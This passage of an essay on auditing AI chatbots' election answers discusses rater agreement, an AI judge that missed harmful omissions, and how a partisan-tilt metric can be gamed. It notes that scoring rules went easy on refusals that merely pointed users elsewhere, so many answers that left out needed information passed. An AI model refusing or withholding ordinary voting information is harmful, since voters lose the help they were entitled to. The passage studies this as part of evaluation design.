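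High agreement among raters would not be enough, because they could all miss the same harm. Gringras had two doctors score 100 medical answers. Their agreement was 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an AI judge agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. Yet the same judge found no harmful omission in 477 of 551 answers that a more detailed evaluation had scored as harmful. Gringras attributes this to the scoring rules, which limited the penalty for any refusal that referred the patient to usable help. Claude Opus carried out the detailed evaluation and was also one of the models under test, so 551 is not a definitive count. Still, an election audit that passed every answer with a link to an official website could miss harmful omissions in the same way.

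Raters should find narrower questions easier to answer. They could record when the voter would act, which documents the voter would bring and whether officials would accept the ballot, instead of giving one general rating for harm. In the study by Wu and colleagues, specialists rated individual actions, and their scores were within two points of each other for 95.5 per cent of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Gringras used a stricter standard, so the figures are not directly comparable.

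Raters will still disagree, especially about how many people would act too late. If their estimates of c for B's errors range from 0.3 to 0.7, the evaluators should report a loss of 300 to 700 votes per 10,000 followers. Comparisons between models may be more certain than the totals if the same raters score every model without knowing which company made it. A rater who overestimates how long voters wait will probably do so for all the models.

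### Errors that cancel out

A company that looked only at T could improve its score by making its chatbot worse. If B made ten more errors that affected a group favouring the Republicans by 60 to 40, its T would fall to zero. But the number of lost votes would double to 1,000 per 10,000 followers, with Democratic losses rising from 300 to 500 and Republican losses from 200 to 500.

Evaluators can guard against this by publishing each party's losses as well as the difference, and by not counting a lower T as an improvement if L has risen. A correction can also be worthwhile even if it increases the tilt. If the company behind A corrected only the five errors that mainly affected Republicans, the margin, previously unaffected, would shift by 50 votes towards the Republicans, but 250 more people would keep their votes. The company should make those corrections immediately and then fix the other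 five.
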